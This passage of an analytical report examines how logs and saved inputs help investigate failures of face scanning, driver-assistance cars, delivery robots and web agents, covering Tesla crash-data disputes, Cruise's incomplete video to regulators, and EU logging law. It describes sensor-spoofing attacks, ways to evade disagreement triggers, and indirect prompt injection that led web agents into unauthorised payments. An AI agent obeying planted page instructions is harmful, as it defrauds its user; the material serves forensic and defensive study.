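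Some of the four may have been people who were not on the list. The system scanned 39,401 faces that day against a list of 1,322 people. At the Laboratory's false alert rate for threshold 40, that many scans would produce about eight false alerts, although a mostly white crowd would probably produce fewer. The rerun also could not find anyone who scored below 40 or whose face the camera never captured clearly.

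Even so, a rerun gives the police possible missed detections to investigate, which the log never does. It needs no new recordings, but staff have to keep the watchlist, which the force normally deletes within 24 hours. Doing this after every deployment would mean scanning everyone in the crowd a second time, so rerunning a few randomly chosen deployments would be a better compromise. Keeping a random sample of unmatched faces would help less, because a 1% sample from the 22 deployments would probably contain at most two missed people.

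Small planted tests would be more reliable, and the police could run them routinely. Each day, 20 new volunteers would go on the watchlist and walk past the van once. Someone would scan their badges, as in the Laboratory's test, so that the count of walks did not depend on the software. On the first day, the force could expect about 18 alerts if the Laboratory's rate were right and ten if the Cambridge rate were. Over 22 deployments, the volunteers would make 440 walks, enough to measure the identification rate to within about five percentage points.

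The volunteers' watchlist pictures should be as old and as uneven in quality as the real ones. The volunteers shouldn't know exactly where the camera is pointing, and some should wear hats or look at their phones. The test would still probably overstate how many wanted people the system catches, because someone avoiding arrest can see the van and cross the road.

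## Who controls the record: evidence from vehicle crashes

The Essex log has no entries for the people the software missed, so better access to it would not reveal them. After a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, the data did exist and reached the carmaker's servers within moments. The victims' lawyers got it five and a half years later, from a computer the police had kept in storage.

### The Key Largo snapshot

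On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of Card Sound Road at about 62 mph, in a 45 mph zone, and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

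After a crash, a Tesla compresses data from its cameras and driving software into one file, which the company calls a snapshot. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what usually happens next. The car sends the snapshot over the mobile network to Tesla's servers, which unpack it and index the files under two numbers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Staff can then produce an "augmented" video, which overlays the software's detections and planned path on the camera footage.

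Tesla's server sent the car an automatic message confirming receipt of the snapshot, according to court records cited by Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking the file for deletion. Unlinking usually removes only a file's directory entry, and the contents stay on the drive until the computer reuses the space.

David Riso, who investigated the crash for the Florida Highway Patrol, had the Autopilot computer but could not read it. In June 2019 he took it and the car's media unit to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that the technician had no training in data recovery and told Riso the file was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched the Autopilot computer on. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding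 evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data at the time of the visit. Switching the computer on was risky because it can install updates as it starts and overwrite an unlinked file.

Riso received the media unit's logs and one forward-facing video from Tesla, but no snapshot. He knew from the NTSB that these cars send crash data to the company, but he could not check what Tesla had received. His final report credited Tesla's lawyer with providing "important evidence".

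Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, and in May 2023 their lawyers began asking for the data. Tesla said it had searched for both index numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In August 2024 the lawyers obtained the two units from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The lawyers' specialist, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected strongly and in October copied the computer's memory directly. He found the snapshot within minutes of opening a copy, along with a record that Tesla had received it. In November a Tesla lawyer still wrote that the data the company had received did not include a snapshot.

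Tesla later admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers since before the lawyers first asked, but it is still unclear why its staff could not find it. The manager of the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the central copy, most likely in a large batch of files and not because of this crash. In its order, however, the court treated the snapshot as having been there all along. Both accounts could be true if someone deleted the index entries but not the files, though neither establishes this.

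### Less than two seconds

In the augmented video that the jury saw, the software detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph a car covers 90.9 feet a second, so the time left was

170 / 90.9 ≈ 1.9 seconds for the vehicle

116 / 90.9 ≈ 1.3 seconds for the pedestrian

The plaintiffs also had a separate log, which Tesla handed over late. They argued it showed the car's radar detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet away. The table shows how fast the car would have been going at impact if it had braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, either immediately or after a driver took 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning.

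| Detection | Time left | Car brakes at once | Driver brakes after 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| Vehicle, 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | 15 mph | 56 mph |
| Pedestrian, 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | 37 mph | 62 mph |

A warning at 170 feet would hardly have helped a driver who was looking for his phone, but one at 350 feet might have prevented the crash. The car gave its only late alert 1.65 seconds before impact, about 150 feet away. The radar log may therefore matter more than the snapshot both sides spent years arguing about, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because car radars of that period also picked up signs and bridges, and the software had to ignore most stationary objects.

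Both sides used the video at the trial. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it showed that the car failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla also argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

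Smith and Schreiber could both be right, since an attentive driver would have seen the stop sign in time and the software could still have warned an inattentive one. The snapshot showed that the software had detected the SUV, though it did not settle who was to blame. Without the snapshot, an investigator would have had to seriously consider that the software had missed the SUV.

### The ruling, the verdict and the appeal

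In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom refused the plaintiffs' request to punish Tesla by entering judgment against it, or at least by treating the car as defective. She did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had meant to withhold or destroy data, and called its conduct a "negligent failure" to find and produce the data in time. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the snapshot and the video, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

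Bloom also found that the delay had not damaged the plaintiffs' case, because they had the data well before the trial in July. That finding was fair, but they had the data only because the Highway Patrol had kept a wrecked car's computer for five years. Adam Boumel, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, still believes that Tesla acted on purpose.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, partly because the jury had heard so much about the missing data. Bloom had ruled that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. One of the plaintiffs' expert witnesses later told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages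 because of a cover-up.

The data dispute probably hurt Tesla's case, but the plaintiffs had other strong arguments. Tesla's manual said drivers should use Autopilot only on controlled-access motorways, yet the car let McGee turn on Autopilot anywhere it detected lane markings.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Carrier Management (2026), and Tesla appealed. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million. A coalition of business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla. The appeal was still pending in August.

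Sole control of the data can also hurt a company that has done nothing wrong with it. Lawyers for five police officers, injured when a Tesla hit their traffic stop near Houston in 2021, alleged in a court filing that Tesla had probably deleted Autopilot data. The lawyers later found that Tesla had not deleted it, according to a correction to Kushner's article. Until Tesla produced the data, nobody outside the company could have known whether the allegation was true.

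### The accelerator in Katy

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he was using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software (Associated Press, 2026). He also said he had passed out on the highway with the software on and remembered nothing more before the crash, according to court documents cited in *NTSB Confirms Texas Tesla Had 100% Floored Accelerator Pedal During Fatal Crash* (Pearl, 2026).

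Tesla gave its account four days after the crash, when its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100%, reached 73 mph, and kept the pedal down even after the impact (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) largely match this account. Data recovered from the car indicated that the driver had overridden the software with the pedal at 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

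The driver was right that the software was on. Like cruise control, Full Self-Driving stays engaged when the driver accelerates. A log that recorded only whether the software was on would have supported his account and pointed investigators towards a software fault. The pedal reading showed whether the command to accelerate came from the driver or the software. A street camera can show a car's path and speed, but not whether the driver is pressing a pedal.

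The reading does not indicate why he pressed the pedal or whether he was conscious. His medical records show no seizure, heart problem, drugs or alcohol. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and the woman's family is suing both him and Tesla. As of July, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

Covering Katy, a local news site, describes the findings as independent support for what Tesla had released. The findings are much better evidence than a company's post on X, because investigators had data from the car itself. But they may not be entirely independent, since Tesla is a party to the investigation and parties normally provide technical help.

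Tesla found and published figures from the Katy crash in four days, but took more than five years to find the Key Largo snapshot. Its systems may have improved since 2019, and the Katy crash drew attention immediately. But the Katy figures also showed that Tesla's software did not cause the acceleration, and a company that holds the only accessible copy of the data can decide how quickly to publish it based on whether it helps the company.

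### Cruise in San Francisco

A company can also hand over a recording without making clear what is on it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

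Cruise had the whole sequence on video and showed footage to officials at a meeting the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. Cruise insisted that it had played the full video. The department learned of the dragging from another agency, asked for the longer video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

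Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to officials, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging and did not point it out. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive them.

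The federal findings were harsher. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, because it had left the dragging out of its crash reports. In November it admitted to the Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

The taxi's data was good enough for engineers hired by Cruise to work out that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which is why the taxi pulled over instead of staying where it was. But regulators had to rely on Cruise, and on a video call, to learn what the company's cameras had recorded.

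### Copies, ports and receipts

The simplest change would be to leave a copy in the vehicle. Deleting the car's snapshot after the upload saves space but leaves the company with the only easily accessible copy. If the Key Largo car had locked the file instead, Riso would have had an intact snapshot in June 2019. Someone would still need to keep the wreck. Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), has had cases in which an insurer sold the car for salvage and its parts ended up all over North America. He advises owners to ask their insurer to hold the car until they know what happened.

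A copy stored in the taxi would not have helped the regulators in San Francisco, because Cruise owned the taxi. Delivery robots pose the same problem, because they carry the evidence back to the operator's depot.

Outsiders also need a way to read the copy. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same journal that a memory card in a Tesla's main computer holds a fuller set of data, but that the data is in a proprietary format and is "super painful" to extract. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not recover the data if the same crash happened today.

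US rules require carmakers that fit an event data recorder to ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available, but those rules do not cover snapshots. A standard port for snapshots, with a published format and read-only access, would have let Riso copy the file without a Tesla technician or starting the car's software. This would have worked only if the car had kept the file, because an ordinary reading tool does not list unlinked files. The new UN rules for automated vehicles could make more of this data available, depending on who counts as an authorised entity.

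A port also makes it easier for thieves and anyone who buys the wreck to read the snapshot, so the snapshot, like the robot's rolling video, needs a key held by an outside party.

Receipts are the easiest remedy, and Tesla's server already issued one, but only to the car. If it had also sent McGee a signed message with the time, the trip number, the file's size and its hash, Tesla could not have maintained that the snapshot never arrived, and its staff would have known exactly which file to look for. With a copy, Riso would have known in 2019 that there was a file to ask for.

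However, the owner may not want to pass the receipt on. The victims were suing McGee and, as Nelson pointed out, had no contract with Tesla. The server should therefore also send a receipt to the police. In San Francisco, the Department of Motor Vehicles would have known how much video to expect if it had a receipt with the recording's start and end times.

A copy held by a third party would have made the biggest difference in Key Largo and San Francisco. If the Key Largo car had sent its snapshot to an accident investigation agency at the same time as it sent it to Tesla, neither the failed search nor the deletion would have mattered. In San Francisco, the agency could have given California's regulators the taxi's full video without waiting for Cruise. A copy would have made less difference in Katy, because investigators recovered the data from the car within weeks, but the public would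 not have had to rely on Tesla's account in the meantime.

Storage is not much of an obstacle. Fourteen seconds of compressed video from eight cameras takes up 112 megabytes at the quality used for the example robot. US police record about six million crashes a year. Assuming two cars per crash, the agency would need about 1,300 terabytes a year even if every car sent a file. A fleet of 1,000 robots needs nearly as much to store a month of rolling video.

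The more serious drawback is that a central collection of crash videos would attract hackers, and police looking for evidence unrelated to the crashes. Encryption with a divided key would reduce this risk, as would a time limit on storage, but the limit would have to be long. The Benavides family sued Tesla almost two years after the crash, and the lawyers first asked for the data two years after that. If the agency had deleted its files after three years, the snapshot would have been gone by then, unless the lawsuit had automatically prevented its deletion.

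## Telling an attack from a fault when the input is gone

In Katy, the carmaker blamed the driver, who blamed the software. The delivery robot's operator could also blame a stranger, by suggesting that somebody pointed a laser at the camera just before the wheel clipped the cane. If no frame survives, the pedestrian can't disprove this. Without the frames, an operator whose robot really was attacked may also spend months looking for a fault in software that worked as designed.

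### Attacks that leave nothing behind

A sticker that makes software misread a stop sign stays on the sign until somebody removes it, but light and sound are gone as soon as the attacker switches off the device. A projected image does not mark the road or damage the lens. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors, which an attacker could carry away, to make lidar report objects that did not exist and miss others that did. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, explains that sound can blur a camera's picture by disturbing the sensors that steady the camera. A loose mounting can also blur the picture.

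The computer's records also look normal, because the attacker never breaks into it and so leaves no strange login or altered file. The sensor correctly measures the light that reaches it, and the software processes the result as usual. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated attacks on lidar, notes that standard cybersecurity defences have difficulty detecting such attacks.

To recognise an attack, an investigator also has to know what ordinary faults look like. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found comparatively little research on faults in the sensors that observe a vehicle's surroundings, especially on their physical causes. It classifies these faults and provides free software that adds them to recorded data. An investigator could use such software to test whether a dirty lens or a failing sensor would produce the same error as the suspected attack.

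### A stop sign for half a second

*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a study led by Ben Nassi of Ben-Gurion University, tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns drivers about hazards and road signs. The researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and the Tesla braked. They also hid road signs in an advertisement on a digital screen. An image that lasted 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reprint of a WIRED article.

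In a test described in *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021), the researchers put a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. The Tesla detected the sign and stopped suddenly, even though its depth sensors had not confirmed it. Nassi told WIRED that this was a "better safe than sorry" choice, and that a car that ignored every unconfirmed object would probably have some accidents. Both products are now several years old, so the tests do not show how a 2026 car would react.

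A car may also react to a false sign after the image has gone. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that commercial cars commonly keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a false sign has to be detected only once. If the car brakes two seconds later, an investigator who looks only at the frame from that moment will see no sign and may conclude that the software made a mistake on a clear road.

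### Hiding a pedestrian from lidar

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so a flat picture does not fool it, but another laser can. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed an infrared laser from the roadside at a car's lidar on a closed road. As the car approached at 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian standing beside the lane at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. In a slower test, a vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program, hit an inflatable car during the attack. Without the attack, it had stopped seven metres short.

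People cannot see infrared light, so a witness would report only that the vehicle failed to stop. A list of detected objects would not help much, because detectors also miss pedestrians when there is no attack. Sato and colleagues found that one combination of lidar and software missed them about half the time at distances of 10 to 40 metres. At that rate, even if an attack always hid the pedestrian, a single missed detection would be only about twice as likely with an attack as without one.

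The raw lidar data is much better evidence. This type of attack replaces the pedestrian with a distinctive random scatter of points, which Sato and colleagues think software could detect fairly easily. If a lidar records 600,000 points a second at 16 bytes each, a 14-second event window takes up 134 megabytes, which is small enough for a vehicle to save along with the video.

### What each record would show

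Suppose somebody projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the pavement in front of the example robot for 0.42 seconds. The robot stops abruptly and a cyclist hits it from behind. The robot has an ultrasonic distance sensor as well as its camera.

| Record kept | What it contains | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frames | 12 or 13 pictures of a flat figure that appears from nowhere and vanishes | The robot stopped for a projected image |
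| Object list, ten times a second | Four or five entries reading "pedestrian" | The software detected a pedestrian, who may have been real, projected or a mistake |
| Hash of each frame | 12 or 13 values that look like all the others | The camera was probably running |
| Disagreement between sensors | The time, and a note that the camera reported a pedestrian where the distance sensor found nothing | One sensor was wrong, because of an attack or a fault |
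| Nothing | | The robot stopped, according to the cyclist |

Only the raw frames would settle what the robot reacted to, and the investigator also needs the frames from before and after the image appeared. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which covers tests with false lane lines projected onto a track, reports that such images look authentic to both cameras and people. The surrounding frames could still expose a projected pedestrian, because a real one doesn't appear fully formed between one frame and the next. The investigator could also run software such as GhostBusters, which Nassi's team built to spot false objects from the light, context, surface and depth in a picture. In the team's tests, it had a true positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives.

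Even perfect frames may not show whether anyone meant to deceive the robot. Starship said an illuminated advertisement was one reason its robot misread the red light in Tallinn. An ordinary advertisement that happens to confuse a robot could look exactly like one that someone altered to confuse it. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the owner's records of what the screen played and who had access to it.

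Slow sampling can miss a brief image. If a log records detected objects twice a second, an image lasting 0.42 seconds has a 16% chance of falling between two entries, and one lasting 0.125 seconds has a 75% chance.

Hashes can help detect a different attack, in which an intruder changes the picture on its way from the camera to the software. If the camera module and the detector each hash the frame, the two values will differ if the intruder changed it in between. If they match, the investigator can concentrate on what was in front of the lens and on the detector itself.

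Even with no record, the investigator can test whether the robot stops for a projected image of a pedestrian. If it does, an attack was possible, but the test doesn't rule out any other explanation.

### Disagreement between sensors as a trigger

Since the raw frames matter most, the robot needs a trigger that saves them even when nobody notices the attack. Disagreement between sensors is a good trigger because it catches both fake and hidden pedestrians and doesn't require a collision. A projected pedestrian shows up on the camera but not on the distance sensor, and a real pedestrian hidden from lidar is still visible on the camera.

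The second sensor should measure something the attacker cannot easily change. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a laser to deceive vehicles that work out their position from lidar. They could detect the attack by comparing the lidar's result with readings from the vehicle's motion sensors, because false laser signals can make the walls seem to move without moving the vehicle.

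Most disagreements will have innocent causes such as fog, glass or dirt. If these lead each robot to save 40 event windows a day, the compressed video will take up only 560 megabytes per robot. But a fleet of 1,000 robots will save 40,000 windows a day, and perhaps none of them will show an attack.

To reduce false alarms, the operator might save a window only when the sensors disagree for at least half a second. An attacker who knows this can show an image for 0.42 seconds without triggering a save. Zhang and colleagues describe projections flashed in short bursts to get past anomaly-detection software. They also describe false satellite signals that start with a tiny position error and increase it gradually, so the navigation software never registers a sudden jump.

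An attacker could also try to make the sensors agree. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added matching false cars and pedestrians to the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes. The detection software accepted the false objects in 342 scenes (85.5%). A disagreement trigger would probably not have saved any data in those cases. However, Khan and Hasan edited the data directly and did not build the equipment for a physical attack. On a real road, the attacker would have to keep both false signals lined up on a moving vehicle, with a timing error of at most tens of milliseconds.

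The operator can make the trigger harder to avoid by also saving a window whenever the robot brakes hard for an object that soon disappears. An attacker who wants the robot to brake will set this off. This trigger would not catch a gradual error in position. A rolling log is better for that because the error has no single moment to save.

### Web pages that change after an agent reads them

An AI agent that browses the web takes its input from pages that other people control. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two real campaigns that the security company Zscaler found in 2026. In one, the attackers set up a site that looked like software documentation and pushed it up the search results. Instructions hidden from human readers were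 meant to draw the agent into a payment scam. The OECD incident database entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says that agents made unauthorised payments, although an AI system wrote that summary.

Zscaler could study the instructions because they were still on the pages when it found them. A site's owner can delete such instructions a minute after the payment, or show them only to visitors that appear to be AI agents. The agent's user would then find only ordinary documentation on the page. Unless the agent had saved a copy of the page, the payment would look like a mistake by the model.

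Public archives sometimes preserve a copy of a web page that an AI read, but they may have copied it on a different day than the AI read it. Google searched Common Crawl, a large public collection of web snapshots, for hidden instructions. According to SecurityWeek, Google found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, efforts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. A suspicious phrase isn't proof of an attack, though. Many of Google's early matches came from research papers and articles about the problem, and an article by Unit 42, a security research team, opens with a request that AI agents not follow the commands it quotes.

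The agent should therefore save each page as it received it. A screenshot is not enough, because planted instructions are often in parts of the page's code that a browser does not display. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found about 15,300 cases of planted instructions across 1.2 billion web addresses, and about 70% were hidden this way. A hash is not enough either, because many pages include a changing advertisement or the time, so a later copy will not match. Saving 1,000 pages of 100 kilobytes takes only 100 megabytes. Pages from behind a login, such as a user's email, need the same encryption and time limits as a robot's video.

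An investigator who has the saved page can replay it to test whether the instructions explain what the agent did, but this may take many replays. In 5,200 experiments with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed such instructions at most 8% of the time, and that the rate was highest among smaller models reading plain text. At 8%, an investigator would need 36 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the agent follow the instructions at least once.

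Voice assistants have a similar problem if they keep only a transcript. The words "send the payment" look the same whether they came from the owner, a television or a recording somebody played outside the window. A few seconds of the original sound could help tell these apart.

### How often attacks happen

Many engineers doubt that attacks on vehicle sensors are common enough to justify more recording. Charlie Miller, who then ran vehicle security at Cruise, told WIRED that the false images of 2020 would not have fooled lidar, and that this "isn't a serious attack against the systems I'm familiar with". Researchers have since fooled lidar too, but Miller was right that a vehicle with several kinds of sensor is harder to attack. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers had tested only four against a system that combined sensors.

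Attacks that work in a laboratory often fail on commercial products. Wang and colleagues tried published methods of hiding road signs on four car models from popular brands. The methods had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. The success rate was under 7%, compared with an average of 52% in the original papers. Hiding a sign is harder than faking one, though, because the attack fails if the car detects the real sign even once.

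Evidence of real attacks on car sensors is also scarce. According to the abstract of an early paper by Nassi's team (IACR, 2020), nobody had yet encountered such attacks in the wild, because attackers risked exposing themselves. The later lidar and camera attacks described here were also tests by researchers. People who want to stop a driverless car have easier methods, such as the traffic cones that protesters put on the bonnets of San Francisco's driverless taxis in 2023. False satellite signals are an exception, since ships and aircraft near war zones regularly receive them.

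The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a brief attack on a vehicle that keeps no frames would probably be recorded as a fault. But glare and missed detections happen every day, so without specific evidence of a laser, a fault is the more likely explanation for the clipped cane. The risk of attack alone justifies saving 14 seconds of data when the sensors disagree, but not keeping a month of street video. The short recording would also help explain ordinary faults. The case for recording is much stronger for web agents, because attackers have already planted instructions on live pages and the agent can save its exact input at almost no cost.

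## Legal duties to log, to delete and to preserve

The law limits operators' choice of what to keep. The EU's AI Act will require some systems to log what they do, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data an organisation may hold and for how long. In the United States, courts can penalise a party that loses evidence it should have preserved.

The AI Act and the GDPR mostly concern different data, although their requirements seem to conflict. The AI Act's logging rules cover events, and the only inputs they mention are those that produce a match in systems that identify people at a distance, such as police face scanning.

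### What the AI Act requires

The logging rules apply to *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as face scanning, hiring or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a toy or a medical device, that must meet one of the safety laws in Annex I. The company that develops a system is its *provider*, and an organisation that uses it is a *deployer*. A company that builds and runs its own delivery robots is both a provider and a deployer.

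| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates and took effect in July 2026. The previous dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Lawmakers postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards were not ready.

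A provider that has sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A shop could therefore buy a face scanner with no log in 2032, as long as the model first went on sale in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the police, must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Events and inputs

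The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and major changes, and events that the provider and the deployer need for monitoring the system.

A logged event need not include the input. The Act has a separate term, "input data", for the data on which a system bases its output, according to the notes in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Article 12 uses this term only for systems that identify people at a distance. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, who checked the results, and the input data "for which the search has led to a match". Lawmakers could have used the same words for every system if they had wanted them all to log their inputs. A robot's log could probably comply with entries such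 as "pedestrian detected, 1.2 metres, path adjusted".

A regulator could argue for a stricter reading, under which a robot needs at least a second sensor or an occasional saved frame. The log has to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk. A missed detection is such a situation, and a log that contains only what the software noticed will never reveal one. However, the article requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which gives providers a lot of discretion.

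For face scanning, the match rule will leave the same gap in EU law as there is in the Essex log. Police will have to keep the face of an innocent person who sets off a false alert, but not the face of a wanted person whom the software fails to recognise. The duty to record the database is more useful to an auditor, because an EU force that records exactly which watchlist it used, and keeps a copy, could rerun its ordinary video while it still exists to look for missed people, as Essex Police once did.

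### Six months of logs, fifteen days to report

Both retention rules set a minimum of six months (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* for providers, the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* for deployers). Storage is not an obstacle for the example robot, whose list of detected objects would take up about 53 gigabytes in six months, even if it worked every day. Compressed video for the same period would take up 6.6 terabytes, but the Act does not require keeping the video.

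Six months is short compared with the time most lawsuits take. The family of Naibel Benavides Leon sued Tesla almost two years after the Key Largo crash. A company that kept its log for only the six-month minimum would have deleted it by then. The minimum also binds a company only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a manufacturer sells a robot to a supermarket chain and the chain holds the logs, the manufacturer has no duty to keep them.

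Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious damage to property (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). Providers normally have 15 days to report after they establish a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. A provider that deletes its video log after 24 hours therefore has to put a hold on the video well before its report is due.

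The provider must also investigate. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later work on the cause, unless the provider tells the authorities beforehand. This protects the software an investigator needs for a replay, but on a literal reading it doesn't cover a routine overnight update, which is not an investigation. The provider could therefore install one and erase the version that was running at the time.

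It is also unclear whether anyone has to report incidents yet. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a notice about draft guidance on incident reports, gives August 2026 as the start of the reporting rules. But the Omnibus postponed both the logging duties and the section of the Act that defines high-risk systems, so until December 2027 a provider could plausibly argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

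### Two unfinished standards

The Act leaves the details to technical standards. A provider that follows a *harmonised* standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, can presume that its system meets the matching legal requirement. Two draft standards cover logging. The European draft, EN 18229-1, is supposed to become harmonised. It refers to the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which helps providers design the log itself.

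VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, describes the drafts as they stood in December 2025. The international draft has three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated checks on performance or safety, and action by a person. For errors, it calls for logging the error code, its severity, which operation failed, whether the system tried again and what it did instead. The draft does not impose a fixed format or call for companies to keep logs indefinitely. Long-term storage is only for logs that the law requires.

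Most of this list covers errors that the software noticed, so the clipped cane would produce no error entry. The European draft could help a little more, because it covers changes in sensor values and surroundings. A provider could treat a washed-out picture as such a change and log that 80% of the pixels had turned white at 2:59. An investigator would then have good evidence of glare without a picture of the street.

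*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard reached its final draft in spring 2026, while the European one reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on the text. Neither was final in June. The timeline *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A provider that wants its log ready for December 2027 therefore has to design it from drafts.

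*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs and errors is not enough when people and AI systems share a task, because many failures come from confusion over who was in charge. It proposes that logs also record each handover of authority, each point at which a person checked the system, and who made the final decision. Its only examples are an invented hiring process and one public case about an airline's chatbot. The proposal suits delivery robots whose operators can take over remotely, because an investigator needs to know whether a person or the software was steering when the wheel hit the cane.

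### What the GDPR limits

Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR matter most here. *Data minimisation* means that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. *Storage limitation* means that an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Neither principle sets a time limit, so the operator has to name a purpose and show how long it needs the data. Investigating accidents counts as a purpose, but keeping data in case it proves useful does not. A record kept to investigate accidents is inadequate if it is too poor to explain one.

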